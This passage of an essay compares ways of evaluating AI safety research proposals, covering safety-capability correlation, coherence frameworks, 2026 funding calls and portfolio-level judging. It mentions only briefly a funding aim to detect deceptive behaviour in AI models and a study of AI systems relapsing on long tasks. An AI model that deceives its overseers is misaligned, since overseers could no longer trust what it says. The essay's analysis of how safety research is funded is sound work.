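A high correlation between a safety score and capability across models doesn't prove that a particular method improves the score by making a model more capable. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a correlation of about 96 per cent with accuracy across language models. It can still be useful for comparing ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, because these adjustments leave its accuracy about the same.

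An evaluator could therefore look at how far a project beats the usual trend. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability goes with three extra points on the start-up's alignment benchmark. If the start-up's training method raises capability by two points and the benchmark score by seven, six of those seven points would be expected from the capability gain alone. The remaining point might be a real gain in safety or might be noise. This comparison would expose the long-task project quite well, but it can't be applied to the relapse study, which has no benchmark score.

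### How firmly a proposal commits itself

Reviewers can also check how a proposal fits together. In *An openness framework for ex ante evaluation of societal impact of research*, Benneworth and Olmos-Peñuela (2024) treat a proposal as a promise and ask whether it is credible, regardless of how large a benefit it promises. They argue that research is more likely to be useful if it depends on what its users already know. Olmos-Peñuela, Benneworth and Castro-Martínez had earlier argued that these users can be other scientists, which matters for exploratory projects because their first users will usually be researchers.

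Reviewers look for two kinds of coherence. Activity coherence means that a single part of the project makes sense on its own, for instance in how it draws on users' knowledge. Project coherence means that earlier parts constrain later ones. In an example from Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, researchers who want to use computing to improve how cities run could treat this as a computing problem or a social one. If they call it a social problem and then propose a theory from computer science, the project lacks coherence because the theory doesn't follow from how they framed the problem.

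By the time researchers apply, they have usually settled how they see the problem and which concepts they will use, but can still change their methods and analysis. A promise to consult users in the final year therefore commits them to very little. They will find it much harder to ignore a user whose question shaped the project from the start.

The relapse researchers could make such a commitment without naming any eventual benefit. They might collect their 300 cases from engineers who supervise AI systems on long tasks, and sort the cases by the categories those engineers already use. The engineers could then understand the results and check them against new cases. If the researchers instead produced the relapses with artificial puzzles, the results might be just as interesting but harder for others to use.

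For the long-task project, a reviewer can cross out the paragraph about accidents and see whether anything else in the proposal would have to change. The start-up would still use the same training data, ratings and benchmark, so its concern for safety doesn't affect the work it plans to do. If it had chosen its training tasks from a record of real accidents, crossing out the paragraph would mean changing how it chose them.

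But this framework measures whether somebody will be able to use the results, not whether that use makes AI safer. The start-up's work could score well because its own product engineers are committed users, even if it does nothing for safety. A mathematician working alone on a theory of what neural networks can learn might score poorly on every count and still produce something that safety researchers badly need. The framework is also largely untested; Benneworth and Olmos-Peñuela proposed refining it through future empirical research.

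### What AI safety funders ask for

In most of their 2026 calls for proposals, AI safety funders asked for some link between the research and lower risk, but they rarely asked for detailed steps. A broad answer could satisfy reviewers at Schmidt Sciences, for example, who consider whether a successful project would advance the science of trustworthy AI and whether there is "a plausible argument" that this would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced systems.

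The same call is stricter about method. Its common reasons for rejection include vague plans ("we will explore…"), new benchmarks without good evidence that they measure the right thing, and no explanation of what people would learn if the project failed. Requiring that explanation is a good rule for exploratory research. If removing the old number didn't reduce relapses, the researchers would have ruled out the most obvious explanation, whereas if the long-task project failed, the start-up would learn mainly that one training recipe didn't work.

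Schmidt Sciences set a narrower aim for its pilot programme on interpretability, which was to find new methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to the listing *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. This approach is similar to Google DeepMind's advice to begin with a setting that looks useful.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October, is more demanding about time. It offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000 for work that uses AI as its main tool. Its criteria include reducing existential risks from AI, showing concrete milestones within one to three years, and "high-risk, high-reward potential". Few projects can meet all three, because a project is usually not very risky if researchers can promise its deliverables.

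The least demanding funding call came from a company, Thinking Machines Lab. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. The company suggests topics but says the list is deliberately incomplete, and invites anyone whose safety project could go faster with more credits to apply. It also says that negative results or impossibility proofs could help establish how far lasting safeguards can go. The company can ask for less because credits cost it less than cash and bring researchers to its product.

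Reviewers for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project looked for pathways for impact when judging whether a proposal was "actionable", one of five criteria. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* shows that the first form had no separate section on impact. It gave applicants 500 words to explain the problem, why it mattered and how they would solve it. The project received over 800 applications in 2025 and announced 60 grants in February 2026.

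The institute then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their theory of change. This is a sensible way to reduce the advantage of people with good advisers, but it came too late for the seven in eight applicants who were not shortlisted.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, most funded projects last between six months and two years, and the institute pays researchers monthly in arrears if they report on milestones. At the end, it checks whether they have met all the agreed outcomes. Manso's model suggests that such terms could discourage exploration more than the question about impact does, unless the institute lets researchers change the milestones when they find something unexpected. The institute has since said, in *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

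None of these calls sets aside money for research without a route to impact. Schmidt Sciences comes closest, because it says its whole programme supports "basic technical research" and its agenda welcomes proposals that match none of its listed questions. Like Nelson in 1959, it argues that companies underfund such work. But it still wants a plausible link to lower risk, so it is funding what the OECD calls oriented basic research.

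Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, took a similar position when it was called Open Philanthropy. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their work to the dangers it had described. It acknowledged that basic research in a pre-paradigmatic field often takes years or decades to become useful, and thought there might still be enough time. But it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and advised applicants to choose another area if they could. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, announced in 2026, seeks founders of ambitious safety initiatives to work on problems that "no one owns".

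These rules partly support Braun's complaint that jobs and funding favour unambitious research. Several funders say they want ambition, but an applicant who can describe only a puzzle would have to name a broad benefit or apply elsewhere.

### Judging a whole portfolio

A funder could instead ask for a route to impact from its exploratory grants as a group. It might fund 20 studies of strange behaviour in models and state publicly that it expects about six to produce a finding that other safety researchers use within three years. The funder, which can see all the proposals and learn from previous rounds, would then be the one making the forecast. People could fairly criticise it if only one of the 20 studies led to anything, but they couldn't blame the relapse researchers for failing to predict how their result would be used.

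One objection is that a funder may not notice weak projects among good ones. If all 20 studies are good and each has a 30 per cent chance of a useful finding, the funder should expect six useful findings. If ten are worthless, it should expect three. The table shows how often each portfolio would pass two possible tests.

| Test after three years | All 20 studies good | Ten good, ten worthless |
|---|---|---|
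| At least three useful findings | 96% pass | 62% pass |
| At least five useful findings | 76% pass | 15% pass |

A funder that wasted half its money would usually pass the easier test. Most such funders would fail the harder test, but so would about a quarter of those that chose well. Repeating the test over several rounds would reduce both errors, but a field that expects powerful AI within a few years may not have time for that.

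The funder can make unproductive work harder to hide by forecasting benefits for the portfolio as a whole but judging everything else project by project. Each project would still need a clear question, a prediction by its first review and a record of what it ruled out. If more proposals met this standard than the funder could fund, it could choose among them by lottery. Publishing every project's results, including failures, would let outsiders see whether the same groups kept producing nothing.

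But a funder should judge harm project by project. Nineteen harmless studies don't make up for one that speeds up dangerous AI, so the long-task project needs scrutiny even if the rest of the portfolio looks safe.

A portfolio also has to contain different bets. If all 20 studies had relied on sparse autoencoders in 2024, most would probably have been disappointing for the same reason, and the percentages in the table would have been badly wrong because they assume that studies succeed or fail independently. Funders would need to check for shared assumptions as well as shared topics.

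Small donors, who back too few projects to rely on averages, could pool their money. The Alignment Project combined support from 16 organisations for 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics. That many projects would be enough for a portfolio test, but its reviewers looked for a pathway to impact in each application.
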